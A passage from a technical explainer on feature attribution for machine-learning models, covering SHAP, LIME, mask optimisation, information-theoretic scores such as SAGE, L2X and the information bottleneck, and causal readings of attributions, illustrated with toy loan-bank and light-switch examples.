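The fit minimises the squared error Σ weight(z) × [v(z) − g(z)]², where a row with k known features has the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

and C(d, k) is the number of sets of size k. For k = 0 and k = d the weight is infinite, which forces g to match v exactly when nothing is known and when everything is. That guarantees completeness.

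For Ben at the OR bank, φ₀ must be 0 and the two scores must add up to 1. The remaining rows are "account only" and "guarantor only", each with an output of 1 and a weight of ½. So the fit minimises ½(1 − φ₁)² + ½(1 − φ₂)² with φ₂ = 1 − φ₁, which gives φ₁ = ½. At the AND bank both outputs are 0, and φ₁ is again ½.

With 15 features, a set of one or 14 features has a weight of 1/15, and a set of seven has a weight of 1/25,740. There are far more medium-sized sets, which partly makes up for their lower weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a regression over all the sets gives exactly the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of the sets, and they found that it reached about the same accuracy as sampling feature orders with fewer runs of the model.

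Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional filling, but KernelSHAP uses marginal filling, which gives the same result only if the features are independent. Researchers disagree about which is right, so anyone who reports "SHAP values" needs to say which kind they mean.

Covert and colleagues show that changing the weights turns the same regression into other methods. If only the full set and the sets missing one feature have weight, the result is one-at-a-time removal. If every set has equal weight, the result is the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power. For a bank with three requirements that must all be met, the Shapley values are ⅓ each and the Banzhaf values are ¼ each, so the Banzhaf values add up to ¾ instead of 1.

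### LIME and its random neighbours

KernelSHAP borrowed its regression from LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* For a text, LIME works like this:

1. Give every word in the text a switch, and start with all of them on.
2. Make several thousand altered copies, each with a random selection of words deleted.
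3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Weight each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Pick a small number of words, K, using the lasso, a type of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Then fit a weighted linear model to those K words. Its coefficients are the scores.

For images, LIME switches off "superpixels", which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, by turning them grey. For tables, it switches off an entry by replacing it with a different value chosen at random.

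Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of posts it had not trained on. But for one post, LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. They found "Posting" in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. LIME had pointed them to a real shortcut that they could not have seen from the accuracy figure.

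The scores depend heavily on the kernel width σ, and neither the model nor the data determines which width is correct. Suppose we fit LIME's linear model to all four combinations of Ben's two features, without limiting the number of features, and let D² be the number of features removed. With σ = 1, each feature scores 0.73 at the AND bank and 0.27 at the OR bank. As σ shrinks, these scores approach the occlusion scores of 1 and 0. As σ grows, they all approach the Shapley value of ½.

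LIME can also give different scores on each run because it draws new random copies. Suppose one run at the AND bank misses the combination "guarantor but no account". A linear model then fits the other three combinations perfectly, with a score of 0 for the account and 1 for the guarantor. A run that misses "account but no guarantor" gives the opposite scores. Missing a combination is unlikely with two features, but a text of 100 different words has about 10³⁰ combinations, so 5,000 copies miss nearly all of them.

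The variation between runs comes mostly from interactions between words, which no line can fit. If a model's output were exactly a sum of one effect per word, the choice of copies would matter much less, since any varied enough sample would lead to the same line. The lasso adds to the variation, because a word near the cut-off can make the top K in one run and drop out in the next.

A narrow kernel can make LIME's sampling noise worse, because when distant copies get little weight, fewer copies have much influence on the result. Ribeiro and colleagues cited this low weighting as the reason their method is "fairly robust to sampling noise", which seems too optimistic. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) studies several sources of uncertainty in LIME and argues that users should not overlook them. Halving the random error takes about four times as many copies. Fixing the random seed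 makes the results repeatable but not more accurate, so it is better to run LIME several times and report the spread.

Testing more altered copies of the input also can't make up for a poor choice of which parts to switch on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Switching off patches of the image doesn't explain this prediction, because the tint is everywhere.

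### Searching for the best mask

We can also let a computer search for the part of an image that matters most. Fong and Vedaldi proposed this in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), after complaining that most existing visualisations were heuristic and had no clear meaning. Their method looks for a small region whose removal lowers the score for the class as much as possible. Trying every region would take far too long, so each pixel gets a number rᵢ between 0 (untouched) and 1 (fully blurred), and the search minimises

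f(x blurred according to r) + λ Σ rᵢ

The second term penalises large masks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The numbers rᵢ are continuous, so the search can follow the gradient if the network's derivatives are available.

Such a search may find scattered pixels that disrupt the prediction without covering the object, much as tiny changes to the image changed the panda's label to "busby". Fong and Vedaldi therefore added a further penalty for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth, connected masks.

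With λ = 0.1, the best mask for the AND bank removes one feature, for a total of 0 + 0.1. Removing either the account or the guarantor gives the same total, so the choice between them is arbitrary, and the feature left in place looks unimportant although Ben needs it just as much. For the OR bank, the best mask removes both features, for a total of 0.2. If λ rises above 0.5, the best mask removes neither, because removing both would give a higher total than leaving them alone. A later version of the method needs no λ because it searches for the best mask of a fixed size.

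### Inputs the model never meets

All of these methods run the model on altered inputs, and the main objection to them is that those inputs may be off-distribution. Suppose again that every real applicant has both an account and a guarantor or has neither. The OR bank and the AND bank then make the same decision about every real applicant. Yet occlusion gives (0, 0) for the OR bank and (1, 1) for the AND bank, because it relies on applicants with only one of the two, who don't exist. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about the function x₁ × x₂, which is the same as AND when the inputs are 0 or 1.

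Training corrects a model's mistakes on the training data but does little to constrain its behaviour on other inputs. This lack of constraint also affects the removal tests that researchers use to grade attribution methods. Dishonest developers can exploit it by building a model that behaves normally on real inputs but responds to altered ones in a way that produces misleading explanations.

The objection doesn't apply to every purpose. If a clerk might enter an account without a guarantor, the bank needs to know what its software would do. But the objection is serious for anyone who wants to explain the decisions the model makes in normal use.

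Conditional filling uses only realistic combinations of feature values. Both banks then have the same value function v, which is ½ when neither feature is known and 1 when either or both are known. Any method that computes scores from v must therefore give both banks the same scores. Covert and colleagues prove that conditional filling is the only feature-removal method that agrees with both the model and the data distribution under the ordinary rules of probability.

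It is hard to do well, however, because averaging over the rows of the table that match the known features requires enough matching rows. If five known features are independent and each has ten equally likely values, only about one row in 100,000 matches. With continuous features such as income, there may be no exact matches. Researchers therefore group similar rows or assume that the data follow a convenient distribution, such as the multivariate normal. Any error in these approximations affects the scores.

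Conditional filling can also give credit to features that the model doesn't use. Suppose a third bank considers only the account. With marginal filling, Ben's account has a Shapley value of ½ and his guarantor has 0. With conditional filling, each gets ¼, because knowing about the guarantor reveals that he has an account.

For images, a generative model can fill the gap with something plausible, as FIDO-CA does. Covert and colleagues cite experiments in which generative filling improved occlusion, LIME and optimised masks on numerous measures. However, the generative model needs training and makes mistakes. If it is very good and we cut out a dog's nose, it will probably draw another nose, and the classifier's output will barely change. The nose then gets a low score even if the classifier relies on it.

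Another option is to stay close to the original input. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) adds a little random noise to the features and measures how much the variance of the output falls when it holds a feature at its true value. It then combines the results with the Shapley formula. Using only a little noise keeps distant, unrealistic inputs from affecting the scores. But unlike removal scores, these don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Saturation is also a problem again. In the example at x = 2, a little noise leaves the output at 1, so the feature scores 0.

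Another option is to change the model so that missing features are a normal part of its input. Covert and colleagues show that if a model learns perfectly from examples with random features hidden, its output for a partial input is the same as with conditional filling. This may not hold if the choice of hidden features depends on the data.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply this idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. During training, they replace anywhere from none to all of the tokens, chosen at random, with a mask token, and the model learns to predict the originals. To explain an output, they mask one input token and record how far the score of the output token falls. The calculation is the same as for occlusion, but this model was trained on masked text.

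This works only for models whose developers planned for it. Most language models are trained to predict the next token from complete text, so their training doesn't include blanks. Developers can add masking in a later round of training, though Madsen and colleagues expect this to give weaker guarantees, or they can train a second model to imitate the original's outputs when features are missing. The scores then describe the retrained model or the imitation, which may differ from the original.

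Any loss of performance from masking is harder to judge. On average, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But it also contains a module that routes its predictions through human-readable concepts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

For an attribution to be faithful, Madsen and colleagues require that training covered the altered inputs and that the scores correctly predict the effect of altering them. Masked training meets the first requirement, but it does not make the scores of single tokens add up when several are removed together. If a prompt gives a person's name twice and either mention is enough for the answer, masking one changes almost nothing, so both mentions get a score near zero, like the account and the guarantor at the OR bank.

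## How much information does a feature carry?

If a prompt gives a name twice, the second mention tells a reader nothing new. Information theory has a quantity for this, a version of mutual information for someone who already knows another variable, Z:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z)

Conditional mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z. In the loan example, the savings account carries 0.05 bits about repayment on its own, but 0 bits for someone who already knows whether the applicant has a steady job.

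Knowing one feature can also make another more informative. Imagine a hallway light with a switch at each end, wired so that the light is on when exactly one switch is up. (This function is called exclusive or, XOR for short.) Each switch is up half of the time, independently of the other, so the light is on half of the time and the uncertainty about it is 1 bit. Someone who learns that the first switch is up is no wiser, because the light could still be on or off. But for someone who knows the first switch, the second one settles the matter:

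I(switch 1; light) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

I(switch 2; light | switch 1) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The same is true if the switches are swapped. So there is no single answer to how much information a switch carries about the light, and anyone who tested the features one at a time would discard both. Suppressor variables behave similarly.

| Feature | What it is informative about | Bits if the other feature is unknown | Bits if the other feature is known |
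|---|---|---|---|
| Either hallway switch | The light | 0 | 1 |
| Guarantor, if half of the applicants have both a guarantor and an account and half have neither | The OR bank's decision | 1 | 0 |
| Savings account (other feature: steady job) | Repayment | 0.05 | 0 |
| Steady job (other feature: savings account) | Repayment | 0.15 | 0.10 |

By the chain rule, the information in a pair of features is what the first carries alone plus what the second adds once we know the first. The order in which we take the features affects how the total is divided between them, but not the total itself.

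Unlike a gradient, mutual information doesn't depend on units, so income in dollars carries as much information as income in thousands of dollars or the logarithm of income. It also has no sign, so the savings account would carry the same 0.05 bits if its holders were the ones who repaid less often. It does depend on the population. If every applicant had a savings account, the account would carry 0 bits, though the bank's formula would still award 40 points for it.

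### From prediction errors to bits

Information and feature removal are closely related through log loss, a common measure of prediction error. If a model gave probability p to what happened, its loss is −log₂ p. A forecast of a 90% chance of repayment has a loss of 0.15 bits if the applicant repays and 3.3 bits if they don't.

Suppose a model is ideal, in that its predictions are the true probabilities p(y | x). Now hide every feature outside a set S, using conditional filling. Averaging p(y | x) over the matching cases gives p(y | x_S), the true probability given the known features. Its expected loss is

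E[−log₂ p(Y | X_S)] = H(Y | X_S)

which is just the definition of conditional entropy. With no features known, the loss is H(Y), so the features in S reduce it by

H(Y) − H(Y | X_S) = I(Y; X_S)

Adding one more feature i reduces it by a further I(Y; Xᵢ | X_S). Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) derive this in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, all removal-based explanations can be interpreted in terms of information.

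Real models aren't ideal. When a model predicts q and the true probabilities are p, its expected loss is higher by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p / q)

This is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p. Suppose an overconfident model predicts 99% repayment for account holders and 41% for everyone else, when the true rates are 82% and 58%. Its average prediction, 70%, is correct. Using that average for everyone gives a loss of 0.88 bits per applicant, while using the model's separate predictions gives a loss of 1.14. By this measure the account contributes −0.26 bits, although it actually carries 0.05 bits of information. The fall in a model's loss therefore depends on both the model and the data.

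SAGE, the global method that Covert, Lundberg and Lee propose, computes Shapley values for this fall in loss. For an ideal model with d features, the score is a weighted average of conditional mutual informations:

φᵢ = (1/d) Σ I(Y; Xᵢ | X_S) / C(d − 1, |S|), summed over all sets S that don't contain i

Each hallway switch gets (0 + 1)/2 = ½ bit. At the OR bank, where the guarantor and the account duplicate each other, each also gets (1 + 0)/2 = ½ bit. Yet we need both switches to predict the light, while we could delete either one of the bank's two columns without losing information. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples that also show that the Shapley axioms alone do not make a score suitable for choosing which features to keep.

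In the loan example, SAGE gives the steady job 0.12 bits and the savings account 0.03. The account gets credit even though an ideal model doesn't use it when the job is also an input. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) makes the same criticism. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE can credit unused features, but think this is sometimes desirable.

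In practice, their algorithm uses marginal filling, because conditional filling is hard. The job then gets all 0.15 bits and the account gets 0. They point out that this brings the scores closer to the model's mechanism and further from the information in each feature. So the formula above doesn't describe the usual SAGE output when features are correlated.

To test SAGE, they trained new models on several thousand subsets of features for each of five datasets, and checked how closely the sum of each subset's feature scores correlated with its model's performance. The correlation was 0.99 for data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign and 0.49 for images of handwritten digits. Scoring features by leaving out one at a time did much worse on the digits, at −0.45, because removing a single pixel hardly affects a retrained model. But scoring each feature by itself matched SAGE on the digits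 and slightly beat it on breast cancer data (0.87 against 0.86). Interactions like the one between the hallway switches don't seem to have mattered much in these datasets.

### Learning which features to keep

Unlike SAGE, L2X ("learning to explain", 2018) explains single predictions. It chooses the k most informative features of each input, using two neural networks trained together. The selector receives the whole input and chooses k features. The predictor receives only those features, with zeros in place of the rest, and is trained to predict the output Y.

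Nobody needs to calculate mutual information for this, because the predictor supplies a lower bound. If q is the predictor's probability for the correct answer, its expected log loss can't be lower than H(Y | X_S), and so

I(Y; X_S) ≥ H(Y) + E[log₂ q(Y | X_S)]

H(Y) is fixed, so training the two networks to reduce the loss also raises the bound. If the predictor is poor, the bound is far below the true information, and the selector may select features that the predictor can use easily rather than the most informative ones.

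Choosing a feature is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so L2X trains with a smooth approximation. The user also has to fix k in advance, and it is the same for every input. INVASE, also from 2018, instead penalizes each feature it keeps, so the number can vary between inputs. It trains its selector by reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that turn out well. This is slow. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) reports that INVASE took 79 minutes on a task that took L2X 3 seconds.

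Both methods have a serious flaw, which the hallway light shows. Write +1 for a switch that is up, −1 for one that is down, and 0 for one that the selector has removed. Let k = 1. Either switch alone carries 0 bits about the light, so the predictor should do no better than guessing. But the selector sees both switches and can work out whether the light is on. It can keep the first switch whenever the light is on and the second whenever it is off:

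| Switches | Light | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | on | +1, 0 |
| −1, +1 | on | −1, 0 |
| +1, +1 | off | 0, +1 |
| −1, −1 | off | 0, −1 |

The predictor only has to look at where the zero is. It is right every time, the bound reaches 1 bit, and the "explanation" names one switch as sufficient. All of the information came from the choice of switch, and none from its position. Researchers call this leakage. (Tests that retrain a model after removing features can suffer from it too.)

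Ellinson and colleagues credit Jethani and colleagues with identifying the problem in 2021. Jethani's group proved that it can occur in two situations. In one, there are at least as many features as labels, so the selector can assign each label its own feature, as in the hallway. In the other, the data follow a decision tree whose branches end in different sets of features. The selected set then reveals the branch, so the selector can omit the features that determined it.

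REAL-X avoids this problem by training the predictor first, on inputs with random features removed. Because the selector plays no part in this training, the predictor can't learn to infer the label from which features the selector chooses. The drawback is that the predictor must learn to handle every possible subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature.

Ellinson and colleagues prove that leakage can occur more widely. They consider "switch features", which matter only through the range their values fall in. In one example, a business sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The training objective is the log loss plus a penalty λ for each feature kept. A selector that doesn't leak information always keeps the temperature, but one that does can drop it on every warm day if the predictor learns to treat a missing temperature as "warm". The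 predictions are just as good and the penalty is lower by λ on every warm day, so the selector and predictor that use leakage get a better training score.

The theorem applies this argument to any switch feature when the replacement is a fixed value such as zero. It also follows that some cheating pair drops the feature at least as often as its most common range occurs. If 70% of days are warm, the system can fail to report temperature on 70% of days. Training may not find this solution, or may find one that drops the feature even more often.

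They tested this on artificial data in which the sign of one of 11 features determined which of the others mattered. That feature was important for every input, but INVASE reported it only about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%, while REAL-X always reported it. The sign is positive half of the time, so the INVASE figure is close to what one would expect from the theorem.

Hide&Seek, their own method, replaces removed features with random values drawn from the data. It also removes features by degrees, so that the predictor receives

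z = m × x + (1 − m) × random value

with a number m between 0 and 1 for each feature, and a penalty on large values of m. This makes the whole system differentiable, and it trained in 5 seconds on the task that took INVASE 79 minutes. Its median score for reporting the switch feature was 100%.

Leakage can occur even when m is always 0 or 1 and the replacements come from conditional filling. Ellinson and colleagues argue that it can't, because the predictor would then receive inputs distributed exactly like real ones, but their proof treats the set of kept features as fixed, while a selector chooses it after seeing their values. In the hallway, the selector could keep a switch that is up whenever the light is on, and the first switch whenever it is off. A fair coin would set the other switch, so the predictor would never see two switches down when the light was on. This leaks about 0.16 bits,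 whereas keeping one switch chosen without seeing the values gives 0.

That is still much less than the full bit that leaks when features are replaced with zeros. In the paper's experiments, Hide&Seek selected the switch feature more than 99% of the time even when the features were strongly correlated, so random replacement seems to work well in practice, though it isn't guaranteed to.

### Adding noise inside the network

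The information bottleneck, an idea from 2000, puts a limit on information instead of on the number of features. It looks for a compressed version Z of the input X that still predicts Y well, by maximising

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

where β sets the price of each bit that Z retains about the input. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) turned this into an attribution method for trained image classifiers in *Restricting the Flow*. They take the activations R of a layer in the middle of the network and replace them with

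Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

Here ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as R, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 for each activation. An activation passes through unchanged when λ is 1 and is replaced entirely by noise when λ is 0. For each image, the method starts with λ close to 1 everywhere and adjusts it in ten steps, looking for the noisiest version that the network still classifies correctly. The network's weights stay the same.

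To charge for information, the method needs I(R; Z), which is the average of KL(P(Z | R) ‖ P(Z)). Calculating P(Z) would mean averaging over every activation pattern the layer could produce. Schulz and colleagues use a normal distribution Q(Z) with the mean and variance of R in its place. This gives

E[KL(P(Z | R) ‖ Q(Z))] = I(R; Z) + KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

The last term can't be negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on the information. This bound is easy to compute because both of its distributions are normal. The method minimises the classification loss plus β times the bound.

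The scores come from the same bound. For an activation that lies t standard deviations from its mean, the number of bits is

[−ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² + λ²t²)/2 − ½] / ln 2

With λ = 0 this is 0 bits. With λ = ½ it is 0.64 bits for t = 1 and 2.1 bits for t = 3, because an unusual value is easier to detect through the noise. To produce the map, the method adds up the bits at each position in the layer and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In a photograph of monkeys, their faces got up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree got almost none.

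These bits measure how much information about the activations gets through the noise, not how much a pixel reveals about the class. Identifying one of 1,000 classes takes at most about 10 bits, while 100 pixels at 3 bits each would add up to 300. Schulz and colleagues present bits as an absolute scale for comparing models and images, but the number also depends on β and the layer, so such comparisons make sense only if those are comparable too.

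A score of zero is easier to interpret. It means the network can make its prediction without that region, though it may still use the region when there is no noise. For example, if a photograph shows two dogs, the method may discard one of them.

In 2020 Schulz and colleagues compared the bottleneck method with ten others on two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. One test measured what share of the highest-scoring pixels lay inside a box around the object. On ResNet-50 the share was 62% for the bottleneck method and 47% for the next best, Guided Grad-CAM. The bottleneck method also came first in most of the tests that removed parts of the image in order of their scores. But Schulz and colleagues had tuned its settings on that kind of test, so the box result is better evidence, at least for finding objects.

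Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to BERT, a language model, in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*. They removed the 11% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the target class fell. On film reviews it fell by 0.23, compared with 0.09 for Integrated Gradients and 0.04 for LIME. On news articles the bottleneck method did slightly worse than both. The choice of layer made a large difference.

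The normal approximation is reasonable in deep layers but gets worse towards the input, where it overestimates the information. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a network classifying a picture of a broom. As the bottleneck moved to earlier layers, the broom gradually vanished from the map. Maps from deep layers, however, are coarse, and stretching them to the size of the input blurs them. Zhang and colleagues therefore find the bottleneck in a deep layer first, then train a generative model to find noise on the input that has the same effect on that layer. The trained model gives a second bottleneck a better approximation than the plain normal distribution, and this bottleneck scores the pixels or word embeddings directly.

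### Estimating information from data

These methods use bounds because mutual information is hard to estimate directly. The obvious way is to count how often each combination of values occurs and put the frequencies into the formula. Suppose the bank's table includes a unique application number for each applicant. Each number occurs with only one outcome, so the estimate is that it removes all 0.88 bits of uncertainty about repayment, when in fact it carries no information about repayment. The same error affects combinations of ordinary features when there are so many that most occur only once or twice.

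Other estimators use the distances between neighbouring data points, or train a neural network to tell real pairs of X and Y from shuffled ones. Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) report in *MIST* that existing methods struggle with many dimensions, small samples, complicated distributions and high mutual information, all of which are common in practice. They instead trained a network on 625,000 artificial datasets with known mutual information, so that it learned to estimate mutual information from data. It needed about half as many samples as the next best estimator. But its training data had at most 32 dimensions, while a small colour photograph has more than 100,000. The method also lacks general mathematical guarantees, so its accuracy on data unlike its training examples is uncertain.

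Conditional mutual information is harder still, since every variable we condition on adds a dimension. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) limit this in *MCIR* by conditioning each feature on only a few others, usually the ones most correlated with it. MCIR is a global method that explains the model's output, Q. For each feature it compares two quantities:

- U = I(Q; feature | its neighbours), the information that only this feature provides
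- J = I(Q; feature and its neighbours together)

The score is 2U / (U + J), which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the bank's model predicts repayment from the steady job alone, and the table also contains savings accounts. The account adds no information beyond the job, so its U and its score are both 0, whereas SAGE with conditional filling gave it some credit. For the job, U is 0.72 bits and J is 1 bit, so its score is 0.84.

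Removing shared information can hide features that the model relies on. If a table lists income twice, once in dollars and once in euros, and each column is a neighbour of the other, both score 0, even if income is all the model uses. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the data alone can't show which of two exact duplicates is the original. Someone has to decide which one is, or score the two as a group.

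The score is also a proportion, so a feature that carries a thousandth of a bit scores 1 if its neighbours carry no information. The two hallway switches each score 1 if they are treated as neighbours and 0 if they aren't. A search for correlated neighbours won't pair them, because they are independent.

Sengupta and colleagues tested MCIR on simulated household electricity data by adding near-copies of the most important feature and checking whether the original four features stayed in the same order. On a scale from 0 (same order) to 2 (reversed), MCIR scored about 0.5 with 10 to 40 copies, while ordinary mutual information scored about 1.3. But with only five copies, ordinary mutual information kept the order and MCIR didn't. Results on real data were mixed.

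The choice of estimator also affected the ranking. Two estimators of MCIR were run on the electricity data, one based on a transformed normal distribution and one on distances between neighbouring points. Their top-ten lists shared about six features. The dataset has 20 features, so two random lists of ten would share five on average.

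## When does an attribution describe cause and effect?

The savings account carries 0.05 bits of information about repayment, and repayment carries the same 0.05 bits about the savings account. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't tell us whether accounts help people repay, whether people who repay go on to open accounts, or whether steady jobs explain both. Those are questions about cause and effect, and an attribution can make two separate causal claims about a feature:

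- The model claim: setting the feature to another value changes the model's output.
- The outcome claim: setting the feature to another value changes the real outcome.

For Ana's savings account, the model claim is true and the outcome claim is false.

We can test the model claim by changing one input, holding the rest fixed and running the model again. The outcome claim is harder to test, because people with accounts differ from people without them in other ways. A variable that influences both the feature and the outcome, as a steady job does here, is a confounder. A randomised experiment removes confounding because chance decides who gets an account. Without an experiment, we need data on enough of the confounders to adjust for them, and a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects.

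### The argument for marginal filling

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional filling and used marginal filling as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. Their argument goes like this:

1. We want to explain the model's output, and the direct causes of that output are the numbers entered into the model.
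2. Those numbers are not the same thing as the facts they describe. They usually match, but a clerk can enter a different income without changing what Ana earns.
3. To see what some of the inputs contribute, we should set them to the applicant's values and leave the other inputs alone.
4. Setting one input changes nobody's circumstances, so the other inputs keep the distribution they have in the whole population.

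It follows that

E[output | do(inputs in S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

and the right-hand side is marginal filling. The argument needs no knowledge of how income, debt and jobs affect one another in the world.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with two fair bits, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal, and a model f = x₁ that ignores x₂. (This is the same as the bank that looked only at Ben's account.) At the input (1, 1), the two fillings give:

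| Filling | v(nothing known) | v(x₁ known) | v(x₂ known) | v(both known) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | (½, 0) |
| Conditional | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | (¼, ¼) |

With conditional filling, x₂ gets ¼ because it reveals x₁. This is consistent with Shapley's theorem, which gives 0 to a feature that never changes the value function v. Here x₂ changes v, even though it never changes f.

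Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, derives the same effect for linear models. If features x₁ and x₂ have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, and the model is f = βx₂, conditional filling gives the unused feature x₁ a score of ½ρβx₁. With ρ = 0.8 and β = 1, someone two standard deviations above average on x₁ gets a score of 0.8 for it.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, and marginal filling came closer to the correct scores. As in the LendingClub test, this result was nearly guaranteed, because they defined the correct score as what marginal filling computes for a linear model.

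The main reply is that marginal filling relies on off-distribution inputs. In the copy example, it runs the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. This is harmless for f = x₁, but it gives different scores to models that make the same predictions on every real input. At (1, 1), the marginal scores are (½, 0) for f = x₁, (0, ½) for f = x₂ and (¼, ¼) for f = x₁ × x₂, while conditional filling gives (¼, ¼) for all three. Conditional filling therefore describes the data better than marginal filling does, but it describes the software less well.

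Rozenfeld nevertheless considers conditional filling "fundamentally unsound". For two features, the conditional scores, (¼, ¼), are the average of the scores we would get if x₁ caused x₂, (½, 0), and if x₂ caused x₁, (0, ½). Rozenfeld concludes that conditional filling treats a correlation as a causal effect running in both directions. The average is correct, but it follows directly from the definition of the Shapley value, which averages over both orders of the features. Conditional filling is a mistake only if someone reads the scores as causal effects. (¼, ¼) is a sensible measure of how much each feature helps us predict the output, because either bit alone determines it.

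Janzing and colleagues show that marginal filling is right for the model claim. Their argument doesn't extend to the outcome claim, though the common name "interventional SHAP" may suggest that it does. Flaxman and colleagues note that marginal filling corresponds to interventions in the world only if every feature is a root of the causal graph, meaning that no arrows point to it.

### Is every perturbation a causal explanation?

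Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat gradients and perturbations as special cases of one quantity, the individual causal effect:

effect of setting xᵢ to α = f(x with xᵢ = α) − f(x)

If α is the baseline value, this is the occlusion score with its sign reversed. If α is xᵢ plus a small h, dividing this by h gives the partial derivative. On this view, the derivatives of Ana's score were already causal statements.

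Changing an input and running the model again is a perfectly controlled experiment, and so is setting the value of a unit inside the network. An attribution that reports the result of such an experiment seems to describe cause and effect in the model, but not every method does this. Conditional filling, for example, gives an attribution of ¼ to a feature that has no effect on the model. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals, so its scores don't measure the effect of any particular change.

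Chattopadhyay and colleagues also object to methods like LIME, arguing that regression mostly finds correlations. This objection seems mistaken, because LIME chooses which words to delete at random. A regression on random changes estimates effects for the same reason that a randomised trial does.

A true causal statement can still be a poor explanation. Removing Ben's account has no effect on the OR bank's decision, but the account may still have contributed to his approval. Researchers have dealt with this either by averaging the effect over many inputs or by asking whether a feature is necessary or sufficient.

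Chattopadhyay and colleagues take the average. Their score for setting feature i to the value α is the average causal effect:

ACE = E[output | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

The baseline is the average of the first term over all values of α, each equally likely within the feature's range. In the copy example, x₁ = 1 scores 1 − ½ = ½ and x₂ = 1 scores 0, the same as with marginal filling. To avoid running the network on the whole dataset for every α, the method approximates it with a second-order Taylor expansion, which needs only the means and covariances of the other inputs. The method assumes that inputs may share a hidden cause but don't affect one another. This is reasonable for photographs, since painting over one pixel leaves its neighbours unchanged, but it fails for networks that generate a sequence by feeding each output back in as the next input, so these need separate treatment.

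Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue against existing methods using the function f = a × b with the baseline (2, 2). Integrated Gradients gives a = 3 a score of 3.5 when b is 5, and 51 when b is 100. They find this misleading because a has the same value both times. But raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100, so local explanations of the two inputs should differ. The average causal effect is the same for both inputs because it is a global measure.

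Averaging can also hide an effect completely. In the hallway with two switches, setting the first switch to "up" leaves the light on half the time, and so does setting it to "down". Both switches have an average causal effect of 0, although flipping either one always changes the light.

Even when the averages aren't zero, they may not add up to the prediction. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts the risk of a heart attack from body-mass index and sleep. Each extra unit of body-mass index raises the risk by 1 percentage point on average, and each lost hour of sleep raises it by 2. For someone with 5 more units and 2 fewer hours than the baseline, these averages add up to 9 points, but the two features may reinforce each other so that the prediction rises by 11. The averages don't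 determine how to divide the extra 2 points between the two features.

The other approach separates necessity from sufficiency. A feature is necessary if the prediction would change without it, and sufficient if it would produce the prediction on its own. Ben's account is sufficient but not necessary at the OR bank, and necessary but not sufficient at the AND bank. Removing one feature at a time tests for necessity, and adding one at a time to the baseline tests for sufficiency. With two features, the Shapley value is the average of the two results, so it is ½ at both banks.

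*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) expresses necessity and sufficiency as probabilities. In its example, a model outputs 1 if x₁ − x₂ is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 1), the output stays 0 whichever features we remove by setting them to zero, so x₁ gets the same score as x₃, which the model never uses. The paper's method, FANS, therefore also tests other inputs with similar values of the feature in question. If x₁ is still 1 but x₂ is −0.5, the output is 1. Removing x₁ then changes the output to 0, while removing x₃ never changes it.

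FANS combines two probabilities:

- PN: when altering the feature changed the output, how likely is it that altering the other features instead would have left the output the same?
- PS: when altering the other features left the output the same, how likely is it that altering this feature instead would have changed it?

Here necessity and sufficiency describe the alteration, not the feature. At the AND bank, removing Ben's account is sufficient to change the decision because the account was necessary for approval. The score is

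PN × P(feature altered, output changed) + PS × P(others altered, output unchanged)

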